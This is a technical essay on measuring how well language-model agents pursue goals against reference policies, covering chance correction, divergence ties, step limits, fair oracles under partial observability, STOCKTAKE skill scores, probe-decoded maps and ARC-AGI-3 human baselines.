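Random moves score well above zero on per-action accuracy. On the open three-by-three grid, a uniformly random move is optimal half the time in the four cells with two optimal moves and a quarter of the time in the other four, which averages to 37.5% over cells. In attempts of up to six steps, about 46% of a random walker's moves are optimal, because it spends more time near the start, where most cells have two optimal moves.

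In a maze without loops, each cell has exactly one optimal move, so the random policy's accuracy is 25%. GPT-OSS-20B's 66.6% accuracy in the densest grids then becomes (66.6 − 25) / (100 − 25), or about 0.55 on the normalised scale. Its accuracy on the open grids is 100%, so its normalised score there is 1 regardless of the random policy's accuracy. Correcting for chance therefore makes the decline with density steeper than it is in the raw percentages.

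Accuracy is also a poor measure of progress, because it depends only on whether each move is optimal from the agent's current cell. An agent that keeps alternating between a step toward the goal and a step back has 50% accuracy, slightly more than the random walker, but never reaches the goal.

Arghal and colleagues also measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action. If P is the agent's distribution over moves, Q is the planner's, and M is the average of the two, the divergence is

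JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) = Σ P(a) log₂ [P(a) / M(a)].

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no action in common. The planner in the study splits its probability evenly among the optimal moves, which causes a problem when moves tie.

If an agent always goes right in a cell where right and down are equally good, P gives 1 to right, Q gives ½ to each, and M gives ¾ to right and ¼ to down. KL(P, M) is log₂(4/3), or 0.415, and KL(Q, M) is 0.208. The divergence is their average, 0.311 bits, even though the agent plays perfectly. An agent that picks uniformly among all four moves has the same divergence.

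| Behaviour in a cell with two optimal moves | Accuracy | Divergence from the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Splits evenly between the optimal moves | 100% | 0 |
| Always takes the same optimal move | 100% | 0.311 bits |
| Picks evenly among all four moves | 50% | 0.311 bits |
| Always takes the same wrong move | 0% | 1 bit |

In such a cell, the divergence cannot distinguish perfect play from random play. The simplest remedy is to compare the agent with whichever optimal policy is closest to its behaviour. The agent that always goes right then has a divergence of 0.

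Small samples add to the problem. Arghal and colleagues estimated the model's probabilities by counting its moves in each cell over all attempts on a grid, because after a chain of reasoning the model gives almost all the probability to one next word. If the model visits a cell only once, the estimate puts all the probability on one move, even if the model would have varied its move on later visits. That cell counts as much in the average as a cell visited many times.

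They found that divergence rose with both size and density. Ties increase divergence, but open grids have more ties than mazes, so ties can't easily explain the rise with density. Since accuracy on the open grids was 100%, any divergence there came from ties, not mistakes.

### Path length and the step limit

Path-length measures distinguish an agent that takes the shortest path from one that wanders and finishes just in time, while a success rate counts both the same. For successful attempts, *DetourBench* divides the minimum number of accesses by the number the agent used, so 1 is perfect and lower values mean detours. In one software task with a minimum of 15 accesses, all five models succeeded every time, but Claude Opus 5 averaged 17.0 accesses, for a score of 0.88, and GLM-5.2 averaged 21.7, for a score of 0.69.

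The ratio can also rank models differently from the success rate. Over all 25 tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 58.7% of attempts and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 61.3%, but GLM-5.2's successful attempts were more direct, with a ratio of 0.836 against 0.803. Such a gap can arise partly because the models succeed on different tasks, but GLM-5.2 still had the higher ratio on the thirteen tasks that all five models solved. The size of these differences is weak evidence about agents in general, because the developers picked most of the tasks for showing differences between the models.

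The step limit decides how much detour a success rate tolerates. Suppose the shortest path has 12 steps and the limit is 18, one and a half times as many. Each move away from the goal wastes two steps, because the agent has to undo it, so it can afford three such moves and the fourth is fatal. Walking into a wall wastes only one step, so it can afford six of those. If errors occur independently, success depends on accuracy as follows:

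| Per-action accuracy | Success if every error is a move away | Success if every error is a bump into a wall |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | 91% | over 99% |
| 80% | 51% | 95% |
| 70% | 17% | 72% |
| 60% | 4% | 37% |

With errors that lead away from the goal, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% cuts success from 91% to 17%. The threshold under this limit is 83% accuracy, or one error in six moves, for any path length. The average accuracy that Arghal and colleagues report falls below this threshold as the grid grows from 11 to 13 cells a side, so a success rate under their limit could drop sharply between those sizes even though accuracy falls by less than five points.

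A loose limit has the opposite effect. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) allowed 400 steps on grids whose shortest paths were 24 to 26 steps long. On a path of that length, an agent with independent errors could move away from the goal two times in five and still reach it in more than 99% of attempts, so success mostly shows whether the agent gets stuck.

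*DetourBench* also sets its limit at one and a half times the minimum, and most failures there were near misses. Of 99 failed attempts, 95 ran out of accesses, and these ended a median of three accesses from the goal. The developers measured the remaining distance by rerunning the search from the point where each attempt stopped. The same calculation works on the grid, where the breadth-first table already contains the distance from every cell to the goal.

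### Language models against classical planners

When an optimal planner finishes, no agent can do better than its plan. A satisficing planner sets an upper limit only if it outperforms the agents being tested, and it is no longer certain to outperform language models.

Older tests used small problems, and early models could not reliably solve even simple ones. The Blocksworld problems in PlanBench, a standard test of language models' planning, have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, according to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine language models with the planner Fast Downward on five kinds of task and found the models strong but inconsistent.

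Corrêa and colleagues wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds, some with as many as 477 blocks, and gave each classical planner thirty minutes per problem on one processor core. A separate program checked every plan the language models produced. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best single planner, Scorpion Maidu, which solved 234. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

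With Scorpion Maidu as the ceiling, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score above 1. But the three classical planners have different strengths, and using the best one for each kind of problem would raise the ceiling to 253 solved problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro would then be slightly below the ceiling on average, far above it on one kind of problem (44 solved against 31) and far below it on another (16 against 34). The planners would probably also solve more if they had even roughly as much computing power as the language models used.

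These counts accept any valid plan, so they don't show whether a model takes the shortest route. Bohnet and colleagues tested that with Gemini 3 Pro, using their formula as the ceiling. They report that the model followed the optimal length on problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while the classical planners failed at around 25, and that its plans were either optimal or wrong. Their totals don't fit that description well. On this set of problems, about 58% of the model's plans were valid but only 21% were optimal. If both percentages cover the same problems, almost two thirds of its valid plans were longer than necessary. When each tower held two goal blocks, only 10% of the plans were optimal, and the valid ones were typically 25–35% too long.

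The classical planners failed because they had only sixty seconds to search among all possible orders of moves, not because the problems are hard. A short program that clears each needed block and then stacks them would solve every problem in the basic set optimally. An evaluator who can write a solver for the specific task gets a much more reliable upper bound on performance than a general planner provides.

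### What falling short of the planner leaves open

A gap between an agent and a correct planner shows that better play was possible, but it can have many causes. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found evidence that failures to plan can reflect at least two separate weaknesses. They gave 1,040 planning questions to open language models with up to 27 billion parameters and fitted statistical models of ability to the answers. A statistical model with two abilities fit best, and strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other.

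Larger models and longer reasoning improved the ability to work out which actions are possible now and what each will change. Neither helped much with working out which situations an agent can ever reach and which ones every successful plan must pass through. Navigating a maze plausibly needs both abilities. GPT-OSS-20B is in the same size range as the models that Huang and colleagues tested, so its errors in dense grids could come from a weakness that more reasoning would not fix. Those errors would then reflect a limit on its planning and would not be evidence of how strongly it pursued the goal.

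A model may make some errors even though it has the information it needs. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time, while the models' stated judgements were right 50% of the time. Comparing only the final action with an optimal planner's therefore cannot show whether the model lacked the information or failed to use it.

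Scoring an agent against the planner also assumes that the agent has the right map and the right objective. Arghal and colleagues point out that a move can be wrong on the true grid but sensible on the grid as the model represents it. An agent that takes a detour to avoid narrow corridors or pick up a key would also lose accuracy. Per-action accuracy counts all of these moves as the same error, so an evaluator has to look at where the errors occur to find their cause. Errors that cluster at dead ends suggest a failure to plan, while repeated wrong moves towards the same object suggest a competing goal.

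## Giving the planner only what the agent can know

Suppose an agent faces two closed doors and the goal is behind one of them. A planner that reads the goal's position from the simulator opens the right door every time. An agent without that information cannot beat 50% on its first choice, however well it reasons. If scores are normalised so that random choice gets 0 and this planner gets 1, the best possible agent without that information gets (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0, the same as an agent that ignores the goal.

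This planner is a privileged oracle, meaning it plans with information withheld from the agent. It is a poor performance ceiling under partial observability, where the agent sees only part of the state that determines the outcome.

Suppose the goal on the three-by-three grid is in either the top right or the bottom left corner, with equal probability, and the agent sees it only on reaching its cell. The privileged oracle always needs two steps. The best an agent can do is walk to one corner and, if the goal isn't there, cross to the other. This takes two steps if the first corner is right and six if it isn't. If the step limit is one and a half times the shortest path, the agent has three steps, so even an agent that follows this strategy perfectly succeeds only half the time. With a limit of at least six steps it always succeeds, but its per-action accuracy averages only 83%, because two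 of its six moves lead away from the goal when it tries the wrong corner first.

The path ratios in *DetourBench* have this problem too, because its search used a map that the agents lacked. A ratio of 0.88 may therefore partly reflect detours that no agent could have avoided.

### Beliefs and the Bayes filter

A fair oracle is a planning oracle that uses only the observations the agent receives. In principle, it is the best possible policy given those observations. To compute it, the evaluator needs a rule that turns observations into probabilities.

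Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, set out the standard construction. A partially observable Markov decision process adds two parts to an ordinary one: a set of observations, and a function Z(o | s′, a) that gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The belief b(s) is the probability that the current state is s, given everything the agent has done and observed so far. A Bayes filter updates the belief after every action in two steps:

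- Predict: b̄(s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), summed over s
- Correct: b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) b̄(s′) / Σ Z(o | s″, a) b̄(s″), summed over s″

The prediction step accounts for changes in the hidden state since the last observation. The correction step multiplies each state's probability by the likelihood of the new observation in that state, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the agent can listen at the doors, and the sound comes from the goal's door 80% of the time. The belief starts at 0.5 for each door. After one sound from the left, the belief in the left door is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. If the goal never moves, a second sound from the left raises it to 0.94, and a sound from the right returns it to 0.5.

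Now suppose the goal switches doors with 10% probability between sounds. The prediction step lowers the belief in the left door from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A sound from the right then lowers it to 0.42, so the right door is the better choice. A filter without the prediction step would give 0.5 and treat the doors as equal. Chattopadhayay and Halder report making this mistake in an earlier version of their algorithm.

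Two histories that produce the same belief call for the same action, so a planner can treat the belief itself as the state of an ordinary Markov decision process. The highest expected return from belief b is

V(b) = max over a of [ r(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ], summed over o,

where r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward and b′ is the belief after observing o. This equation also settles when to gather information. If the right door is worth 1, each listen costs 0.1 and the goal stays put, then choosing at once is worth 0.5 on average and listening once is worth 0.7. Listening twice, and a third time if the sounds disagree, is worth only 0.66, so the fair oracle listens once and then chooses.

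An agent that also listens once and follows the sound succeeds 80% of the time. It scores 0.6 against the privileged oracle and 1 against the fair one.

Exact solutions are rarely practical. The problem is PSPACE-hard even with a fixed number of steps, so no known method solves large cases in reasonable time. Most fair oracles therefore combine an exact or approximate belief with a simplified way of choosing actions.

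### How much of a shortfall is missing information

*Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) compared several references on one simulated coding task, small enough that the expected cost of any policy could be calculated exactly. The paper measured cost in minutes, so lower is better.

| Who chooses | Information used | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged controller | The hidden state | 18.82 |
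| Belief-tracking controller | All observations so far | 27.9 |
| Optimal table | The current observed state | 29.94 |
| Claude Opus 5, after reasoning | The current observed state | 32.21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, quick judgement | The current observed state | 32.96 |

Claude Opus 5 wastes 13.4 minutes compared with the privileged controller. Of these, 9.1 minutes are due to the controller having information that no available move would reveal to the model. Another 2.0 minutes are the gap between the belief-tracking controller and the table. The model could not have saved these because it had to name one move for each observed state, without a history. Only the remaining 2.3 minutes, about a sixth of the total, come from the model's choices. A fair reference must therefore have the same memory and observations as the agent.

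The planner must also account for the uncertainty in its belief. When Vatsa and Eiers made a controller act as if the most likely hidden state were certain, it got stuck in loops and took 238.8 minutes. All of these figures come from a single world whose contents and probabilities Claude wrote, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

### A fair oracle for a stock-ordering task

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) builds a larger task around a fair oracle. The agent orders stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks and tries to keep the total cost low. Each week it reads a dashboard, decides how much to order, from which supplier and by which sea route, and writes down its reasons. The cheapest sea route has a base price of $4 a unit and takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the next week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

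Six hidden processes cause the trouble: demand, supplier health, freight prices, port congestion, batch quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each moves at random between normal and stressed conditions, and the agent sees only symptoms, most of which are noisy. The supplier scorecard always reads one level better than the supplier's actual health, and the first week of a real canal closure looks exactly like a false alarm.

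The processes don't affect one another, so the belief splits into six smaller beliefs that a program can update exactly. The agent's orders don't affect the processes either, so a random seed fixes every shock and symptom in advance, and all policies face the same ones over the 26 weeks.

The oracle updates its six beliefs from the dashboard that the agent reads. It then samples about 200 possible futures, estimates what each option on a short menu would cost in them, and takes the cheapest. The floor is a textbook rule that ignores the symptoms. Every week it orders enough to bring the stock on hand and in transit up to

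S = μL + zσ√L = 20 × 4 + 1.67 × 4 × √4 ≈ 93 units,

where μ is average weekly demand, σ its spread, L the number of weeks an order must cover and z a safety factor. This is a sensible rule and not random play, so a score below 0 does not mean that an agent did worse than chance.

Deb and Krishnan call the normalised score "skill" and calculate it from costs:

skill = (floor's cost − agent's cost) / (floor's cost − oracle's cost)

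On one seed, the floor cost $9,101, the oracle averaged $6,932 over 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Claude's skill was therefore (9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932) = 562 / 2,169, or 0.26.

They ran each of four models once on each of 50 seeds and finished in July 2026. A second language model read the reasons the agent gave each week and recorded which of the six processes the agent described as a current problem. Each model faced 283 stress episodes, meaning unbroken runs of weeks in which one process was under stress.

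| Model | Episodes named | Mean delay, weeks | Mean skill | Median skill | Seeds cheaper than the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

All four models named most of the problems, usually in the week the problem began, but their costs differed widely. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have negative mean scores, so a rule that ignored every symptom would have done better on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still beat that rule on more than half the seeds, but a minority of seeds with very high costs pulled its mean down.

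The written reasons show that agents could diagnose a disruption correctly and still underreact or overreact. On one seed, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised port congestion in week 16 and skipped its sea order. By week 22 it had no stock left, but it ordered nothing because it thought the 104 units stuck behind the blocked port were enough. It went four weeks without stock, and each week cost it $660 to $823. On another seed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure. It locked in its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 units on top of 117 already in transit, although demand was about 20 a week. Its skill on that seed was −1.45.

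Deb and Krishnan also measured how often each model ran short of stock in weeks when it had correctly named a problem. The rates ranged from 24% for Grok 4.5 to 34% for Claude Sonnet 5, and reached 34–43% on the seeds with long port congestion. A lower rate does not necessarily mean a better model, because an agent can avoid shortages by overspending. The rates also partly reflect how bad the weeks were. Every model ran short more often in stressed weeks it had diagnosed than in those it had missed, presumably because severe problems are easier to notice.

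### What the oracle's advantages and limits do to the score

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly in acting, not in working out the hidden state. The evidence supports a weaker claim, because a model can name a problem and still be wrong about it. Claude Sonnet 5 named the port congestion but misjudged how it would affect the shipments it was counting on. A good order depends on how long the congestion will probably last, and the naming test doesn't measure how well the model estimates that.

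The test also has no penalty for false alarms. An agent that reported trouble in all six processes every week would name every episode with no delay. Deb and Krishnan leave calm weeks out of all their measures, so the short delays of the two weakest models could partly come from a habit of seeing trouble everywhere. That habit would also help explain overspending.

The oracle has one disclosed advantage over the models. Its filters use the simulator's true probabilities, such as the chance that congestion lasts another week, while the models get only a description in words. An agent that reasoned perfectly from the prompt would still have to guess these numbers, so part of its shortfall would come from missing information. An evaluator could remove this advantage by printing the probability tables in the prompt or by making the oracle estimate the probabilities from what it observes.

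The oracle's limited options have the opposite effect. It considers only three order sizes: nothing, four weeks of expected demand or six. It also never buys the reports that reveal the true state of the canal or of the cheapest supplier, which the agents can buy. A better planner with the same observations would probably spend less, which would raise the ceiling and lower every positive score. Of the 196 runs with a defined score, 33 scored above 1. Deb and Krishnan attribute this to luck on individual seeds, since a policy that is best on average can lose on a particular seed. Luck surely contributes, but the oracle's limited options could too, and the scores don't show how much is due to each.

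On one seed the floor cost less than the oracle's average. Skill is not meaningful there, so the averages exclude that seed, but it still counts in the tally of seeds on which each model beat the floor. A truly optimal policy could copy the floor's orders and so would never do worse on average, but this oracle can order only amounts on its menu, and the floor often orders amounts that are not on it.

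Deb and Krishnan started with 200 candidate seeds, discarded those on which the floor and the oracle cost nearly the same, and deliberately included many with several problems at once. The scores therefore measure performance over hard stretches in which reading the symptoms helps, not over an ordinary half-year of ordering.

These objections to the oracle don't affect the comparison between an agent's cost and the floor's. Grok 4.5 did worse than the floor on 29 of 50 seeds whatever the ceiling is, although each of those seeds was run only once.

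### Simple strategies as fair references

A reference policy that uses the same observations as the agent and gets a better result shows that the agent could have done better, even if the policy isn't optimal. This is useful when no one can compute the fair oracle.

*Failing to Explore* (2026) divides each model's reward by the highest reward available in the task instance. An agent with a limited number of queries may have no way to find that maximum, so a score of 0.6 could be excellent or poor. But simple scripted strategies that explore for a while and then use the best option found beat the models on every task and with every query budget, so the models could have earned more reward. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, often settled on a local peak early and spent most of its remaining queries around it.

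Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, found a similar gap when measurements are noisy. In their simulated laboratory, an agent with a fixed budget must divide its tests between new candidates and promising ones it has already tested. On a synthetic set of candidates, all five language models made a worse final pick than a basic scripted strategy. Three used most of their budget on repeat tests. Giving models a list of untried candidates reduced the repeats, which suggests that they had trouble coming up with new candidates, not only with weighing the evidence.

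### Errors that no sensible strategy would make

In early trials of their grid study, Arghal and colleagues hid part of the map. A cell became visible when the agent came within three cells of it with a clear line of sight, and then stayed visible. The model also received the full history of its moves. Even with high reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B still backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. The more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. Both models' reasoning focused on the next step and almost never mentioned past moves. Arghal and colleagues suspected that the models had not been trained on similar problems, and went back to fully visible grids.

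They describe these trials but don't say how many there were, and judging whether an agent backtracked "needlessly" requires a standard. Some backtracking is unavoidable on a hidden map. In the example with two possible corners, even the best policy must turn back in half its attempts. Heading for a known dead end is a clearer mistake, because a fair oracle would have no reason to go there unless it held something useful.

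Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, supply such a standard without choosing one best policy. Their agents move through a grid and see only the contents of the current cell and the directions open from it. The grid contains tasks, some of which require others to be completed first, and the last one is the goal. Random codes replace the task names, so the models can't guess the order from what the names mean. A task is ready when the agent has found it and completed its prerequisites.

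At each step, the measure lists the destinations that would be useful given what the agent has found:

| Situation | Useful destinations | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| No task is ready | Unvisited cells next to visited ones | Explore |
| The goal is ready | The goal's cell | Use what it knows |
| Other tasks are ready, no unvisited cells remain | Cells with ready tasks | Use what it knows |
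| Other tasks are ready, unvisited cells remain | Both kinds | Either |

A move that enters a new cell or completes a ready task is never an error. Any other move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination. With several destinations, however, an agent could wander back and forth forever while always getting closer to one of them. To catch this, Park and colleagues compute a "stale score" for the moves made since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a task:

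S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of separate loops in the agent's path, e is the total number of third and later uses of any connection between two cells, and n is the total number of third and later visits to any cell. When there are several useful destinations, a move that raises S is an error. The allowance of two comes from the classical result that the best way to explore an unknown network crosses each connection at most twice, once in each direction.

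If the agent starts in the centre of the three-by-three grid and goes up, back, down and back again, its fourth move is an error because it brings the agent to the centre for the third time. In larger loops, most of the useless moves can go uncounted. An agent that walks twice round a square of four cells makes eight useless moves, but only the fourth and eighth count as errors, provided that each move brings it closer to some useful destination.

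The software records an error as an exploration error in the table's first situation, as an exploitation error in the second and third, and as both in the last. It then divides each count by the number of steps in which that kind of error was possible.

Across the 13 models that Park and colleagues tested, the logarithm of exploration errors accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success rates, while exploitation errors accounted for 0.6%. Part of the relationship between exploration errors and success is built into the test, since an agent that doesn't search can't find the tasks it has to complete. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but in the second half of an attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to go straight to known targets, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept visiting new cells on the way. Scoring both against a single optimal path would have penalized at least one of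 them for a difference in style.

A short summary of past observations, which added no new information, raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63.0% to 92.6% (17 to 25 of 27 attempts) and cut its exploration error rate from 0.297 to 0.053. The model had already received all the necessary facts but had not used them, which fits the neglect of past moves that Arghal and colleagues saw. Any fair oracle has perfect memory, so a model can fall short of one because of its harness as well as its decisions.

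The measure has a serious gap as a test of goal-directedness because entering a new cell never counts as an error, even when the goal is ready and the agent knows the goal's location. An agent could therefore ignore the goal and explore the rest of the map without making exploitation errors, as long as each move took it into a new cell. The error rates also depend on the situations an agent gets into, and Park and colleagues advise against using them alone to rank models.

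### Planning on the map the model seems to have

Comparing an agent with a fair oracle assumes that the agent draws the right conclusions from what it sees. If the agent might have a mistaken map, an evaluator can instead check whether each move is optimal given what the agent believes. The evaluator then needs independent evidence of those beliefs, because almost any move is optimal under some belief.

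Arghal and colleagues looked for that evidence inside GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify what the model represented in each cell of the fully visible grids. The probe labelled roughly 70–75% of cells correctly. It located the agent and the goal to within two cells on average, but it recovered walls poorly. The researchers then ran the planner on each map decoded by the probe.

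On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate internal maps, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, cause a substantial share of the failures.

To judge the 57.9% figure, we need to know how often a wrong move would fit a map unrelated to the model's beliefs. The paper doesn't report this rate, but we can estimate it roughly. On an open grid of n by n cells with the agent and goal in random places, a given move is optimal with probability n / (2(n + 1)), which is 44% on a 7 by 7 grid and 47% on a 15 by 15 grid. In a maze without loops, the probability is 25%. It could be nearer 50% if the agent avoids walls, because a wrong turn in a corridor becomes correct whenever the random goal lies in that direction.

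At a wall density of 0.2, 88.4% of the wrong moves fit the decoded map, far more than the 25–50% that chance could explain. In the densest grids, where the model made the most mistakes, the figure is 37.4%, which a random map might match. A proper control would shift the decoded agent and goal by random amounts as large as the probe's typical errors and run the planner again. Another option is to use maps decoded from other attempts.

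About 87% of moves were optimal on the true grid, so it also predicts the model's behaviour slightly better than the decoded map does. The published percentages imply that on the largest grids, about 13% of moves fit only the decoded map and about 13% fit only the true grid. On the smallest grids, about 1% fit only the decoded map and about 9% fit only the true grid. In open grids, every move was optimal on the true grid but 5.4% were wrong on the decoded map, so those apparent errors must come from the decoding.

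Arghal and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from reducing a blurred map to a single position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions for each, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the true grid did. But every added candidate makes more moves count as optimal, so this result also needs a random control. Timing may be another cause, since the probe decoded the map before the model began to reason, and the model could have corrected its mistakes before it moved.

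The model also may not use the information that the probe reads. Arghal and colleagues replaced the activity in one layer with activity from a run in which the agent or goal was in a different place. This did not change the model's move in any of 456 trials, which included the layer and positions from which the probe had read its maps. Replacing the activity in all layers at once did change the move. The information that guides the model's moves therefore seems to be spread over many layers, so a map read from one layer may leave out some of what the model acted on.

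## Choosing a reference when no planner can solve the task

A planner needs a list of possible actions, a rule for what each action does, and an exact test of success. Mazes and simulated warehouses have all three, but most work that people would give an agent does not.

In a software task, the agent can write any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 texts of 1,000 tokens, so no search can try them all. For some goals, such as writing the shortest program that produces a given output, there can't be a general shortcut either, because no algorithm can compute the length of that program for every output. In a research task, a planner would also need the results of experiments nobody has run. If someone asks an agent to tidy up a folder of documents, they may not have decided what the best result would look like.

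When a task can only be passed or failed, an evaluator can still set the ceiling at 100% if someone has passed it, since that proves it is possible. Setting the ceiling is harder when results vary by degree, such as how fast a program runs, how much a delivery schedule costs or how many steps the agent took.

### Four substitutes for the optimum

| Reference | What a score of 1 means | How it ages |
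|---|---|---|
| Skilled humans | The agent did as well as these people did with their time, tools and pay | It stays put while agents overtake it |
| Written reference solution | The result is as good as one particular piece of work | Agents overtake it, or learn it from published copies |
| Best result known | Nobody is known to have done better | Every new record lowers all earlier scores |
| Proved bound | Nobody can do better | It changes only if someone proves a tighter bound |

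Suppose an agent has to schedule 100 hours of work on three machines. No schedule can finish in less than 33.3 hours, because that is how long the work takes if no machine is ever idle. The agent's schedule takes 36 hours, and the shortest known schedule takes 35. The agent scores 35/36, or 0.97, against the shortest known schedule and 33.3/36, or 0.93, against the lower bound.

The best known schedule takes 35 hours and the lower bound is 33.3, so the agent could have saved at least one hour but no more than 2.7. Because the true optimum lies between those two figures, a score of 1 against the bound may be impossible. If someone later finds a 34-hour schedule, the agent's score against the best known schedule will fall from 0.97 to 0.94, although the agent's own schedule hasn't changed.

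Human results and reference solutions, like the best known result, prove that a certain level of performance is possible. They are usually weaker evidence about the optimum, since a better result may already exist.

### How human actions enter the ARC-AGI-3 score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games played on a coloured grid of 64 by 64 cells. In the prompt, the agent is told to win, but not what winning involves or what the controls do. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) scores agents by how many actions they need compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time.

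The developers also estimate how few actions each game takes once a player fully understands it. That number would be an unfair ceiling for newcomers, who must also use actions to learn the rules. Any privileged oracle has this flaw. A fair oracle would need a probability for every set of rules a newcomer might consider. No one has such a list, so the human players' results serve as the reference instead.

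Ten members of the public tried each game, and the developers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, they rank the people who completed it by number of actions and take the upper median, for example the third of four or five. If this human baseline is h actions and the agent takes a, the agent's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes this as a quadratic penalty on unguided exploration. To save money, the official tests stop an agent at five times the human action count, where finishing the level would score 4%.

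Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Levels the agent doesn't complete are worth nothing, so the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The total score is the average over games.

A total of 100% means that the agent finished every level about as efficiently as a typical successful person. It may have used more actions on some levels, because an agent that needs 10% more actions than the baseline on the last level can make up for it by being 15% more efficient on the others.

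The baseline describes only the people who solved the level. If only two did, the upper median is the higher of their two action counts. Participants also earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for using fewer actions, so they could probably have solved the levels in fewer.

The developers screened the games against random play. They ran a random policy for up to a million steps and required that it complete no level after the introductory one. They also mapped the states a player can reach and used the map to calculate or bound the chance that random play wins, with a limit of 1 in 10,000 per level. Introductory levels can be easier, and random play wins one of them once in 355 attempts. The random baseline is still so close to zero that leaving it out of the formula makes almost no difference.

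Systematic search can still score points on games that pass this screen. In a trial competition in 2025, the two best entries tried as many actions as they could to find a solution, and the winner scored 12.58% on games it had not seen. The penalty for extra actions limits the scores of such methods but does not reduce them to zero.

The score leaves out everything that happens between actions, including reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model. It also leaves out time and money. An agent could therefore work out the rules from a few moves, test thousands of plans on its own copy of the game, and be scored only on the moves it finally makes.

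### One human baseline and two results for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports headline results from September 2026 in which Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider's adapter on the same semi-private games.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. The headline figures come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is large at every setting:

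| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The human baseline is the same in every cell, so a score relative to humans describes a model together with its harness. Neither harness gives the single correct measure of the gap between Astra and people. The standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. The adapter is closer to the human test in one respect, because the participants could remember what they had just been thinking.

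Astra probably fell short of people because it lost information. Keeping its earlier reasoning almost closes the gap, and there is no reason why that should make it more committed to winning. An evaluator testing goal-directedness who saw only the 62.7% result might instead conclude that Astra pursues the goal less fully than people do.

The 99.9% score has a different weakness, which is that it is so close to the maximum that it can't reflect how far Astra beat the baseline. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, but an agent that only just matched the baseline on every level would have scored about the same. ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even when they solved a game, but found that once a frontier model understands the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently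 as a person.

People still played the games at a far lower cost. Astra's run with the standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 each, while the human participants received about $12.78 per game they tried, before bonuses.

Comparisons between models go wrong when the harness changes unnoticed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although the 7.8% came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already attributed much of Sol's low score to the official harness. The Decoder reports that Sol scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and compression. That is almost five times 7.8%, so OpenAI must have measured its tripling from a different starting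 point.

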